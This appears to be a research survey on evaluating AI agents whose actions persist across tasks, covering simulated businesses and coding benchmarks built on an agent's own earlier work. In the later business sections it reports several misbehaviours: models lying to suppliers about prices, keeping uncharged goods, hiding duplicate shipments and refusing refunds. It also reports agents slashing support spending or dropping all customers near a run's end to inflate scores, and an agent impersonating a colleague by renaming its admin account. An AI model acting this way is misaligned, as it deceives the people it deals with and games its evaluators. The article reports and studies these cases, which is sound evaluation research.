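# Evaluating AI agents when their actions have lasting consequences

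## Why evaluations usually reset, and what resetting hides

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, querying databases, sending emails or buying things. It reads the result of each action and picks its next step. Developers and researchers test agents before giving them real work. In nearly all the well-known tests, they set up a fresh copy of the agent's surroundings for each task, grade the result as soon as the agent stops, and throw the copy away.

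*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents moving from one-off tool calls to persistent workspaces, where files, terminals, browsers and logs stay in place from one job to the next. In real work, if an agent corrupts a file in such a workspace on Monday, the file is still corrupted on Tuesday, both for the agent and for everyone else who uses it. Persistent evaluation tries to test agents under these conditions. It is harder than evaluation that resets the environment between tasks, and evaluators have good reasons to reset.

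### The parts of an evaluation

A model needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its tool calls and manages its notes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats evaluation as measuring the model and harness together, since every score depends on both. The environment state is everything the agent's actions can change, including files, databases, running programs, money and other parties' behaviour. A run is one complete pass through an evaluation, from starting state to final grade.

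The grader is the program, person or other model that assigns the grade. Graders often check the state and ignore the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's scheme, for example, the outcome of a flight-booking task is whether a reservation exists in the database, even if the agent says it has booked the flight. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) formalizes this idea by giving a task an initial state s₀ and a set of acceptable final states. The agent succeeds if its run ends in one of those states, each of which contains the changes the user wanted and leaves the relevant existing data intact.

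A reset returns the environment to a fixed starting state before the next task or run. In *ClawForge* (2026), which generates tests for command-line agents, a reset puts the task's starting data in place, starts the software the task depends on and builds the grader before the agent takes its first step. An evaluation is episodic if the evaluator resets between tasks, so that no task affects another, and persistent if later tasks start from the state left by the agent's earlier actions.

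The episodic design is easiest to see in three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024. One of them, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), collects 2,294 coding problems from the histories of 12 Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, together with the code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch. The evaluators apply the patch and run the project's tests to check that the new behaviour works and that the patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. The best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a later version, Anthropic says current models score above 80%. Each new problem comes with code that human developers wrote, so a model never has to build on its own earlier patches.

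*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's back office, with 812 tasks for agents to carry out in a browser. Some of the tasks change the sites' data. Each site runs in a Docker container, a sealed package of software and data, so the evaluator can delete the used container and start another from the original. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a toolkit that automates this step. It gives the example of an agent that edits a user's bio, which the next agent should find unedited.

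In *τ-bench*, a customer-service test by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the final database with the single correct one. The simulated customer receives only its instructions and the current conversation, so bad treatment in one conversation cannot make it angrier in a later one.

### What resets provide

The most obvious benefit of resetting is that every agent starts from the same state, so their scores can be compared. Even with resets, small differences in set-up affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the machine configurations with the most and the fewest resources. The gap between top models on a leaderboard is often smaller than that. Scores would be even harder to compare if each agent also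 worked in an environment that its own past actions had altered.

Resets also keep runs statistically independent. To measure how reliably an agent succeeds, Yao and colleagues defined pass^k as the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for one task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. They then average the estimates over tasks. This calculation is not valid if one run leaves behind something that affects the next. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history from earlier runs. Leftovers can also lower scores, since files and exhausted memory from one run can make several others fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent.

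Resetting also takes little time. Restarting a WebArena site takes between a few seconds and a minute, according to Zhou and colleagues, and tasks that only read data need no restart. Evaluators can run independent tasks in parallel, but dependent tasks have to run in order.

The last benefit of resetting is containment, since anything the agent breaks is only a copy. This holds only as long as the evaluator controls the whole environment. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), on training agents to operate phones, describes a case where that control is incomplete. A full reset of a phone takes several minutes, and it doesn't delete a post the agent has made on social media. The training setup instead returns the phone to the home screen after each episode and leaves other changes in place, with an occasional full reset so that accumulated changes don't make the tasks trivial.

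### The chain that a reset cuts

Most agent tests rest on the same simple model. At step t the environment is in state sₜ, the agent takes action aₜ, and the two together determine what comes next:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

In WebArena, the websites' code defines a deterministic rule T. In τ-bench, the database follows a deterministic rule, but the customer's replies involve chance. In both, actions affect the future through the state, so an early action can matter a hundred steps later if the change it made is still there. A reset replaces the current state with s₀, so the score omits every effect that would have appeared later, however large. Suppose two agents complete a task, but one also damages a table that the grader does not check. Both get the same grade, and the reset erases the damage, which was the only evidence that they differed.

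*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement the episodic contract and describes it as convenient "precisely because it makes the past irrelevant".

Resetting can hide the benefits of persistence as well as the damage. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares research agents that keep their state across a series of related tasks with agents that start each task afresh. The agents that kept their state reached a first valid solution sooner, by as much as 9.2 minutes for one model where the usual time limit was 30 minutes, though the agents that started afresh often caught up near the deadline. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, researchers reset the agent's code environment once partway through. The reset helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly with the state it kept, and hurt where it had been doing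 well. Part of that pattern may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers sorted tasks by the same scores they then used as the baseline, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on a second attempt.

### Four things that can persist

"The environment persists" can mean several things, and an evaluator can keep one of them while wiping the others.

An agent's actions can have effects that last after its run ends. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The account was still renamed when the run ended. This does no harm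 in a simulation, but in a real company, messages meant for Turner could go astray until somebody noticed.

The code, reports and tables that an agent produces can also persist, and the agent must later extend them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that builds an intermediate table and forgets to filter out deleted records. Every later analysis that reuses the table gives inflated figures, even though nothing crashes and each later query may itself be correct.

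A third carrier is the agent's memory, which includes the notes, saved skills and conversation history that the harness feeds back to the model. Even when the agent's environment has been fully reset, its behaviour can differ because of something false it wrote down earlier. *PAST-Bench* (2026) isolates this kind of persistence by running matched pairs with the same model, harness settings, prompt and tools, varying only access to the retained state.

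Finally, other parties react. Customers leave, suppliers raise prices, and colleagues stop trusting the agent's reports. In the simulated company in *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), mistakes surface later through lost customers and a damaged reputation. Reactions are the hardest of the four to build because the evaluator has to supply a rule for how people respond, and the test result depends on that rule.

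The categories overlap in places. Ding and colleagues count permissions, login credentials and open commitments as persistent state, and an agent's promise to a customer exists partly in the agent's notes and partly in the customer's expectations. The division is useful mainly because the remedies differ. For example, restoring the agent's memory to an earlier version does not change the renamed account back.

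### Length is a separate matter

Agent tests have grown much longer, but long tests do not necessarily carry state from one task to the next. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) points out that recent coding benchmarks include tasks of up to 20 hours, each still a single episode with one grade at the end. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks in which agents write entire code repositories also start each task from a reset codebase. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a recent test of long computer tasks, loads a prepared initial state for its websites and keeps each agent's data under a separate browser cookie so that agents cannot contaminate one another's state.

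A long episode contains some delayed consequences. An agent that picks a poor design in hour 2 of a 20-hour task will run into problems because of it in hour 15, and the final grade may reflect that. But the grade misses what would have happened after the task ended, such as the next feature request or the next engineer having to read the code. Long single tasks may also test memory very little. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes this point about SWE-bench and WebArena, where everything happens in one session and the model can reread the history as long as it fits in its input.

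Even short tasks can make a persistent evaluation, as when two ten-minute tasks share one database. Zeng and colleagues use tasks that are both persistent and long, with 5 to 15 steps of two to four hours each. Every step starts from the files the agent left at the end of the previous one.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent does one task a day. In a clean environment it succeeds 95% of the time. Its first failure leaves a defect that nobody repairs, and from then on it succeeds 80% of the time. In this invented example, a test that resets the environment after every task would measure a 95% success rate, while a test that never resets it would measure an average that falls toward 80% as the days pass.

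The environment is still clean at the start of day t only if all the previous t − 1 tasks succeeded, which has probability 0.95^(t−1). Expected success on day t is therefore

0.95 × 0.95^(t−1) + 0.80 × (1 − 0.95^(t−1)) = 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.95^(t−1).

This gives an expected success rate of 95% on day 1 and about 83% on day 30, with an average of about 88% over the 30 days. By the start of day 15, the environment is more likely than not to contain a defect. An episodic test of the same agent on the same tasks yields 95% however many times the evaluator repeats it, because every repetition measures day 1. The episodic score implies 1.5 failed tasks in the month, compared with about 3.6 under the persistent calculation.

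The example assumes that all tasks are equally hard, that a success never leaves a defect, that ten defects do no more harm than one, that nobody repairs anything, and that the agent learns nothing from its earlier work. Most of these assumptions are doubtful, and some make the drop in scores look too small while others make it look too large. An agent could easily pass a task and still leave a defect like the table with the missing filter. Deng and colleagues found that errors in a codebase piled up faster than agents could fix them, and that scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38.03% in continuous work, a far steeper drop than in the example. Results from the research agents that kept their state suggest that learning makes the drop smaller.

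Repair matters most here. If the agent had a 50% chance each day of finding and fixing the defect, its success rate would settle at about 94%, whereas without repair it sinks towards 80%. An episodic test would score both agents at 95%, even though they would perform very differently in deployment.

### What stands in the way

To tell such agents apart, an evaluator first has to build an environment that preserves the effects of the agent's actions and keeps responding sensibly for weeks of simulated time. The environment also has to retain some of the comparability that resets provided. If each agent's earlier actions leave it in a different state, a low score on day 30 may reflect poor work that day or a serious mistake on day 3. Some designs address this by running the same later task from two starting points. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance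 Harder?* (2026) does this with the human developers' code and the agent's own. Other designs use snapshots, which are saved copies of the state from which a run can resume.

It is also hard to tell which action caused which result. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and mark where each fault began. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs with human labels, the model placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. These figures depend on one model's reading of the logs, and many of the runs were only a few dozen steps long. In a persistent evaluation, the fault and the symptom may lie in different tasks, weeks apart, with hundreds of unrelated actions in between.

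The evaluator has to grade the agent at some point, usually before all the results are in. For example, a customer who has decided to cancel but hasn't yet done so still counts as a customer on the last day of a simulated quarter.

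## Simulated businesses where early decisions take effect later

Simulating a business is one way to build an environment that keeps responding to an agent's actions for months. Customers and suppliers react slowly, so decisions naturally take effect after a delay. An evaluator can run a simulated year in hours and use the bank balance as the score.

A simulator can delay a consequence in two ways. It can schedule an event for a later day. For example, an agent sells a faulty product on Monday and receives the refund request on Friday. It can also store a quantity that each day's actions change only slightly, such as a reputation, so that poor decisions do little harm in a week but serious harm over a quarter. Scheduled events and stored quantities are both part of the environment state, even when the agent cannot see them. Effects become coupled when several outcomes depend on the same stored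 quantity. If one reputation score determines demand for every product, a mistake with one product reduces sales of all the others.

### A software company over 500 days

CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues' simulated company, uses both kinds of delay. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional firm that sells software subscriptions. The firm starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the firm's cash after 500 days. The agent has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, funding development, negotiating with large clients and other tasks. A database of 19 tables holds the company's records. The agent can take any number of actions in each simulated week before it moves the clock forward.

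Cash changes each day according to a simple rule:

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ + Yₜ + Aₜ − Kₜ

Here Bₜ is the cash on day t, Yₜ is that day's subscription payments, Aₜ is income from adverts inside the product, and Kₜ is the day's costs. The costs include servers, computing, support and operations, development, advertising and market research. The company pays each cost on the day it incurs it, but each subscriber pays only once every 30 days. Most decisions therefore affect Kₜ immediately and Yₜ weeks later.

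The link between spending and later income runs through the customers, whom the simulator models one by one in 26 groups. Each customer has a private budget and demands a certain quality at each price. Satisfaction on a given day depends on the gap between the quality the customer perceives, Qₜ, and the quality the customer demands at the current price, qₜ. The simulator stores a running average of that gap:

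Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(Qₜ − qₜ)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly satisfaction changes. If λ were 0.95, for example, a sudden and lasting drop in quality would take about two weeks to produce half its eventual effect on S.

The agent sees cancellations, support tickets, revenue and a simulated social media feed, but never S itself. Each of these signals can be misleading. Angry customers are more likely to post than contented ones. Some customers cancel for reasons unrelated to the company, such as a budget freeze, so a rise in cancellations may not be the agent's fault.

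Satisfaction feeds into a reputation score for each customer group, and the expected number of new prospects is proportional to that score. A 10% fall in a group's reputation means 10% fewer expected prospects from the same advertising budget. Reputation also spreads. When it changes in group g, the simulator adds a fraction of the change to each related group h that the agent has discovered:

Rₕ ← Rₕ + ζ·W₉ₕ·ΔR₉

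In this formula, the subscript 9 stands for group g, W is the influence of g on h, and ζ scales the spillover. Poor service to one group of business clients can therefore reduce sales to another group that the agent has served well.

### What a cut in support spending does

Suppose the agent halves its spending on operations and support. Costs fall that day, and the cash balance looks better at once.

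In the following days the support team closes fewer tickets, and outages become more likely. Customers with open tickets perceive lower quality, and their relationship with the company worsens. Dissatisfied customers also raise more tickets, which adds to the backlog. Revenue barely changes for a while, because most customers have already paid for the month. On their billing day, customers cancel if they find no plan good enough for its price. Every cancellation damages the group's reputation, especially if the customer was very unhappy. Fewer prospects then arrive in this group and related ones. If the agent restores the support budget, the tickets clear, but the customers who left do not automatically return.

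Losing even a small share of subscribers can cancel out the savings from a cut to customer support. Suppose a company has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $25 a month, and it spends $500 a day on support. Halving that spending for 30 days saves $7,500. If the cut causes 1% of subscribers to leave, the company loses $2,500 a month, and three months of lost revenue cancel out the saving. A test that ended on day 30 would record the cut as a success. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would increase the loss, and the money saved by serving fewer customers, which would reduce it.

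The same cut costs almost nothing on day 480, because the simulation ends before most of the harm occurs. The stronger models exploited this. On day 469 of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a cash forecast in which weekly operations spending fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol went further and reduced its customer base to zero by day 420. These choices make sense when the score counts only final cash, but the owner of a real business would object to them. An evaluator could count the remaining customers as an asset, but would then have to decide how much they are worth.

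Bankruptcy is the one consequence that nothing later can reverse, because the run ends if cash falls below zero. Mathematicians call a state that a process can never leave an absorbing state. Small risks of bankruptcy add up when repeated, so an agent that runs a 1% risk each week has only about a 49% chance of surviving all 71 weeks. Timing also matters as much as profit. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year of online retail, two runs with GPT-5.5 went bankrupt as early as day 17, before any of their sales revenue had reached the account.

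### Rules, random numbers and a yardstick

Chen and colleagues wanted success to depend on running the company well and not on exploiting flaws in the simulator, so explicit formulas decide almost everything, including whether a customer subscribes and how a large client bargains. Letting a language model play the other parties makes conversations more natural, but Chen and colleagues point out that a supplier played this way can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. In E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules settle every price and concession, and a language model only puts the supplier's decisions into words. This seems to me the better compromise for most purposes, since it keeps the dialogue natural without giving up control over the economy.

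Random events need similar care. The seed determines a fixed list of random numbers for a program to draw from. If the whole simulator shares one list, an agent that commissions one extra piece of market research uses up a number, and every later event draws a different one. Two agents with the same seed would then face different economies as soon as they behaved differently. CEO-Bench gives each component its own random number generator, so with the same seed, market research uncovers new customer groups in the same order whatever else the agent does.

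A final balance also means little without a baseline. CEO-Bench's reference policy is a short set of fixed rules that doesn't use a language model. It sets prices once, targets one customer group, spends a constant amount on development and advertising for that group, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. It finishes with $15.76 million without doing market research, negotiating or using social media.

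That figure overstates how good the policy is, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules on seed 42, the same seed the models faced, and kept the best. The policy also uses the simulator's internal table to choose the best advertising channel, while the agents have to work out which channel is best from sales data. A fairer comparison would use a policy chosen on some seeds, tested on others and limited to information available to the agents. Even so, the result shows that a simple, steady strategy could earn a great deal in this economy.

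### Three models made money

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Judged by their best runs, only three models ended above the $1 million starting balance: Claude Fable 5 with $12.63 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.31 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.40 million. No model did as well as the reference policy, and four went bankrupt in all three runs. These results date from mid-2026 and do not cover GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

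Ranking models by their best run hides the risk of bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, its average is $3.77 million. Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt once, so its average must lie between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, and it ranks first by both best run and average. Three runs on one seed are very few, and another seed could favour a different strategy.

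In the best run, Claude Fable 5's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as it paid for development, capacity and customers, and the profit came much later, which shows why early grades are misleading here. Every week, Chen and colleagues also asked each agent to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. These forecasts are a useful addition to a slow test because they give an early sign of whether an agent understands the delays.

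Delay is only part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, which keeps raising customers' expectations, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested made a profit. They interpret this as a sign that the models are also weak at short-term planning, but a shorter run also leaves less time for early spending to pay back.

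### Vending machines

The best-known business simulator, Vending-Bench, is older and simpler. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulations and in real shops, released it in 2025. In it, an agent stocks a single vending machine and sets the prices. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models of the time fell into "meltdown" loops, invented facts and made legal threats.

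The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers through web searches, orders by email and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. If it fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after a deal, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

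GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in late September 2026 with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol was second with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 third with $11,182, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The newest entry, Claude Fable 5.2, ranked 12th in November and suspected throughout that it was in a test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元.

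Secondary sites often compare these scores with a "human baseline" of about $63,000, about four times what GPT-6 Astra earns. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the leaderboard, attributes the number to Andon Labs and describes it as an estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. Such an estimate depends on assumptions about demand and supplier prices, and it shouldn't be read as the score of people who ran the machine.

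Vending-Bench 2 contains fewer long delays than CEO-Bench. He et al. criticize vending simulations in general for their short delays, since an agent that sets a bad price sees sales drop the next day. Balances also tend to grow steadily once an agent has found good products and suppliers. The test therefore depends more on steady work and hard bargaining than on investment that pays off months later.

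### Clients who hide the cost

In YC-Bench, early contracts affect later ones mainly through client trust. The agent runs a startup for a year with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and pays monthly salaries. Each completed contract builds trust with that client and slightly reduces trust with the others. Greater trust can eventually halve the work that a client's later contracts require. Each completed contract also raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, so an agent that spreads its work over many clients has a higher payroll but gets little of the benefit from trust.

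About a third of the clients offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, the simulator multiplies the work by at least three, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. If the agent misses the deadline, it loses 35% of the advertised fee and some standing in the market. The agent can identify these clients only by their record of failed contracts. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of history, so the agent has to write down which clients to avoid before the evidence disappears.

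He and colleagues tested 12 models on three seeds. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with the most money on average, $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million. Seven models finished below their starting capital on average. In two-thirds of runs, the agent never mentioned a blacklist in its notes. Agents also did not always follow the good rules they wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that it should take one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn without inspecting them.

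He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to a failure to detect bad clients. Their results list 14 bankruptcies among the 36 model runs, and 47% of 14 is not a whole number, so the figure cannot be a simple count of those runs. The broader finding that failing to detect bad clients contributes to bankruptcy seems better supported, since the three best models accepted far fewer of these clients' contracts than the other models did.

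### An online shop with real demand data

A simulated economy with invented customers may not resemble a real one. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reduces that risk by taking demand from a year of records for 98,843 products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The agent runs an online shop for 365 days and acts every 12 hours. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders, it immediately buys the product from a supplier, but it receives the customer's payment only some days after delivery. A sudden rise in sales can therefore leave the shop short of cash.

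When a customer places an order, the simulator determines whether it will end in a refund or a bad review, but hides this until the order reaches that stage. Bad outcomes then lower the shop's rating, which affects demand for every product it sells. Demand drops in steps, by 20% when the rating falls below 3.8 and by more than half of what remains when it falls below 3.3. An outcome's weight in the rating halves every 30 days, so a damaged rating can recover if the agent stops selling the products responsible.

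Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses, three times each, for 48 runs. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in a harness called Hermes, finished with 27.3% of the average net assets of the human participants. There were only three human participants, none with experience in e-commerce, and each completed one run through a dashboard over five days. The humans had lower profit margins than most of the models but finished ahead because they sold more, with 9,442 orders on average against at most 3,398 for any model configuration.

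Many agents did less as the year went on. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and it took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to 3 because it believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. This was wrong, because demand for each product in the simulator is independent of the others. A false belief like this does little damage on any one day, and the agent gets no error message that would alert it to the mistake.

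### Why the rankings differ

Claude Fable 5 came first in CEO-Bench but earned only about $5,700 in Vending-Bench 2, where GPT-5.6 Sol earned $9,619. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026), where six agents trade with one another in a coffee supply chain, Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished just ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the explanation is that the simulators reward different skills. Andon Labs observes that the best vending agents keep working at a steady rate and find good prices, often through persistent negotiation. CEO-Bench rewards database analysis and well-aimed investment, and YC-Bench rewards good notes. But the harness may matter just as much. Six models appear in both CEO-Bench and MerchantBench, and their order among themselves is as follows:

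| Model | CEO-Bench | MerchantBench, ReAct | MerchantBench, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 6 | 6 |

ReAct is a minimal harness that offers only the shop's own tools, while Hermes adds code execution, planning, memory and saved skills. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. The correlation between model rankings in CEO-Bench and in MerchantBench with ReAct is 0.83, but between the two harnesses within MerchantBench it is only 0.37. For these models, changing the harness altered the ranking more than changing the business did. Most of that difference comes from Qwen3.7-Max, whose results in Hermes varied widely over just three runs, so the comparison is suggestive at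 best. CEO-Bench also provides evidence that the harness matters, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse in their makers' own coding harnesses than in the simple one that Chen and colleagues wrote.

The simulators also use different baselines. No model beat the reference policy in CEO-Bench. In SMB Bench, a 90-day wholesale simulator from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), 3 of 16 models beat a fixed buying rule. In MerchantBench, 10 of the 16 combinations of model and harness beat a rule-based shopkeeper. These counts depend as much on how carefully each team tuned its rules as on the models, so beating a simple rule in one simulator is not comparable to beating one in another.

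### What the balance leaves out

A bank balance shows how much an agent earned but not how it earned it. In September 2026, Andon Labs read the logs of three new models and found that all three had deceived suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then falsely told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes and refused most customers' refund requests. Each of these behaviors can raise an agent's final balance.

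Deception was not necessary for a high score. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, the top earner, never lied. A model can also avoid one kind of misconduct and still commit another. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times in games against other agents but still lied to suppliers. The leaderboard doesn't show either fact. Earnings on E-Commerce Bench similarly don't show how well a model avoids fraud. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models there but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

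In real trade, a supplier who discovers a lie may refuse further orders or warn others. A simulator can include such reactions, much as MerchantBench makes bad orders lower the shop's rating. Lying would then hurt the agent's business later. But the designer would have to choose the chance of discovery and the size of the penalty, and an agent that judged the lie worth the risk would still earn more. Andon Labs reports misconduct separately from financial results, which avoids having to set a penalty but requires someone to read thousands of messages per run.

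## Coding tasks that build on the agent's own earlier work

If an agent writes a program badly and then has to extend it, the bad code itself makes the work harder. The designer doesn't have to make up a rule for what follows from a mistake, as they would for customers' reactions in a simulated business.

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for changes that meet an immediate need but make later changes harder. This debt can take two forms, which need different remedies. The code may work but be so tangled that every later change takes more effort, or it may contain an unnoticed mistake that later changes may depend on.

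### Carrying the code forward

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, test whether agents can live with their own design decisions. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps, or checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program that meets the first specification. At each later checkpoint it gets a new specification and the folder it left behind. If xᵢ is the specification at step i, yᵢ the resulting code and π the agent, then

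yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

Each checkpoint begins in a new conversation, so the agent's only record of its earlier work is the files in the folder, including any notes it left there.

In one problem, the agent builds a code-search tool over five checkpoints. The first version searches Python files for exact text or simple text patterns. The second also handles JavaScript and C++. The third matches code by its structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version faces large rewrites at checkpoints 2 and 5, while one that puts all language handling behind a common interface mostly has to add parsers.

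If the evaluator swapped in a reference solution after every checkpoint, both agents would start checkpoint 5 from the same well-designed program, and the first agent's poor design would not hurt its later results. In the formula, yᵢ₋₁ would no longer depend on the agent. The test would become a series of separate tasks on a growing codebase, and it would no longer measure how an agent's earlier work affects its later work.

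The agent must also be free to make bad design choices. Orlanski and colleagues specify only the program's external behavior, such as its commands and output format, and let the agent choose the internal structure. They hide the tests because visible tests can reveal a good structure. They also withhold the test results, so the agent can unknowingly build on a mistake.

### Measuring untidy code

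Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of untidiness. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each extra branch or loop. Each function f gets a complexity mass based on its CC and its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

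Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

A hypothetical program has one large function (complexity 20, 100 lines) and ten small ones (complexity 4, 25 lines each). The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. The next feature needs five more branches and 44 more lines. If the agent adds them to the large function, its mass rises to 25 × √144 = 300 and erosion rises to 0.60. If the agent writes a new function instead, erosion falls to about 0.45.

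The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are either wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ duplicated lines| / total lines

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as variables that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function had a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, and the agent had never written a shared helper.

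Code written by humans deteriorates too, so Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements on 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in agent code and 0.34 in the human repositories, while verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in agent code.

Comparing the levels of erosion and verbosity in agent and human code seems more trustworthy than comparing how fast they rise. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature, whereas a commit (a saved change in a project's history) may alter only a few lines, so the two steps involve different amounts of work. Erosion rose in 53% of human repositories, but that figure covers only 196 of the 473. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human repositories with enough history, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

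Telling agents to write cleaner code helps, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much it reduces initial erosion. The abstract says up to a third, and a later summary says up to 62.3%. The results table doesn't show which is right, because it averages over all checkpoints. On that average, a prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut erosion by roughly 34% to 57%, from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5. In most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, and GPT-5.5 fully passed fewer checkpoints with the prompt than without it.

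### Strict and isolated success

A checkpoint counts as a strict success only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. One unrepaired mistake at checkpoint 2 can therefore rule out strict success for the rest of the problem. Isolated success requires passing only the tests for the new features. A third score, core success, covers only the behaviour that the specification states or shows outright.

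GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate of the 15 models, at 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints). Snorkel AI, a funder of the project, lists 14.29% in the leaderboard on its *SlopCode Bench* page, which is one checkpoint fewer. GPT-5.5's isolated rate was 28.1%, or 55 checkpoints, so at 26 checkpoints the new features worked but something older was broken. Its core rate was 66.8%. No model solved any problem from start to finish. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

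In SlopCodeBench, core success fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The drop could come from deteriorating code or from harder specifications at later checkpoints. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because no agent attempts checkpoint 5 from a good version of checkpoint 4. The drop that Deng and colleagues found in continuous work has the same two possible explanations. A control run would need to start agents from a reference solution to the previous checkpoint, though supplying one in the main run would defeat the purpose of testing agents on their own earlier code.

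### The same task from two histories

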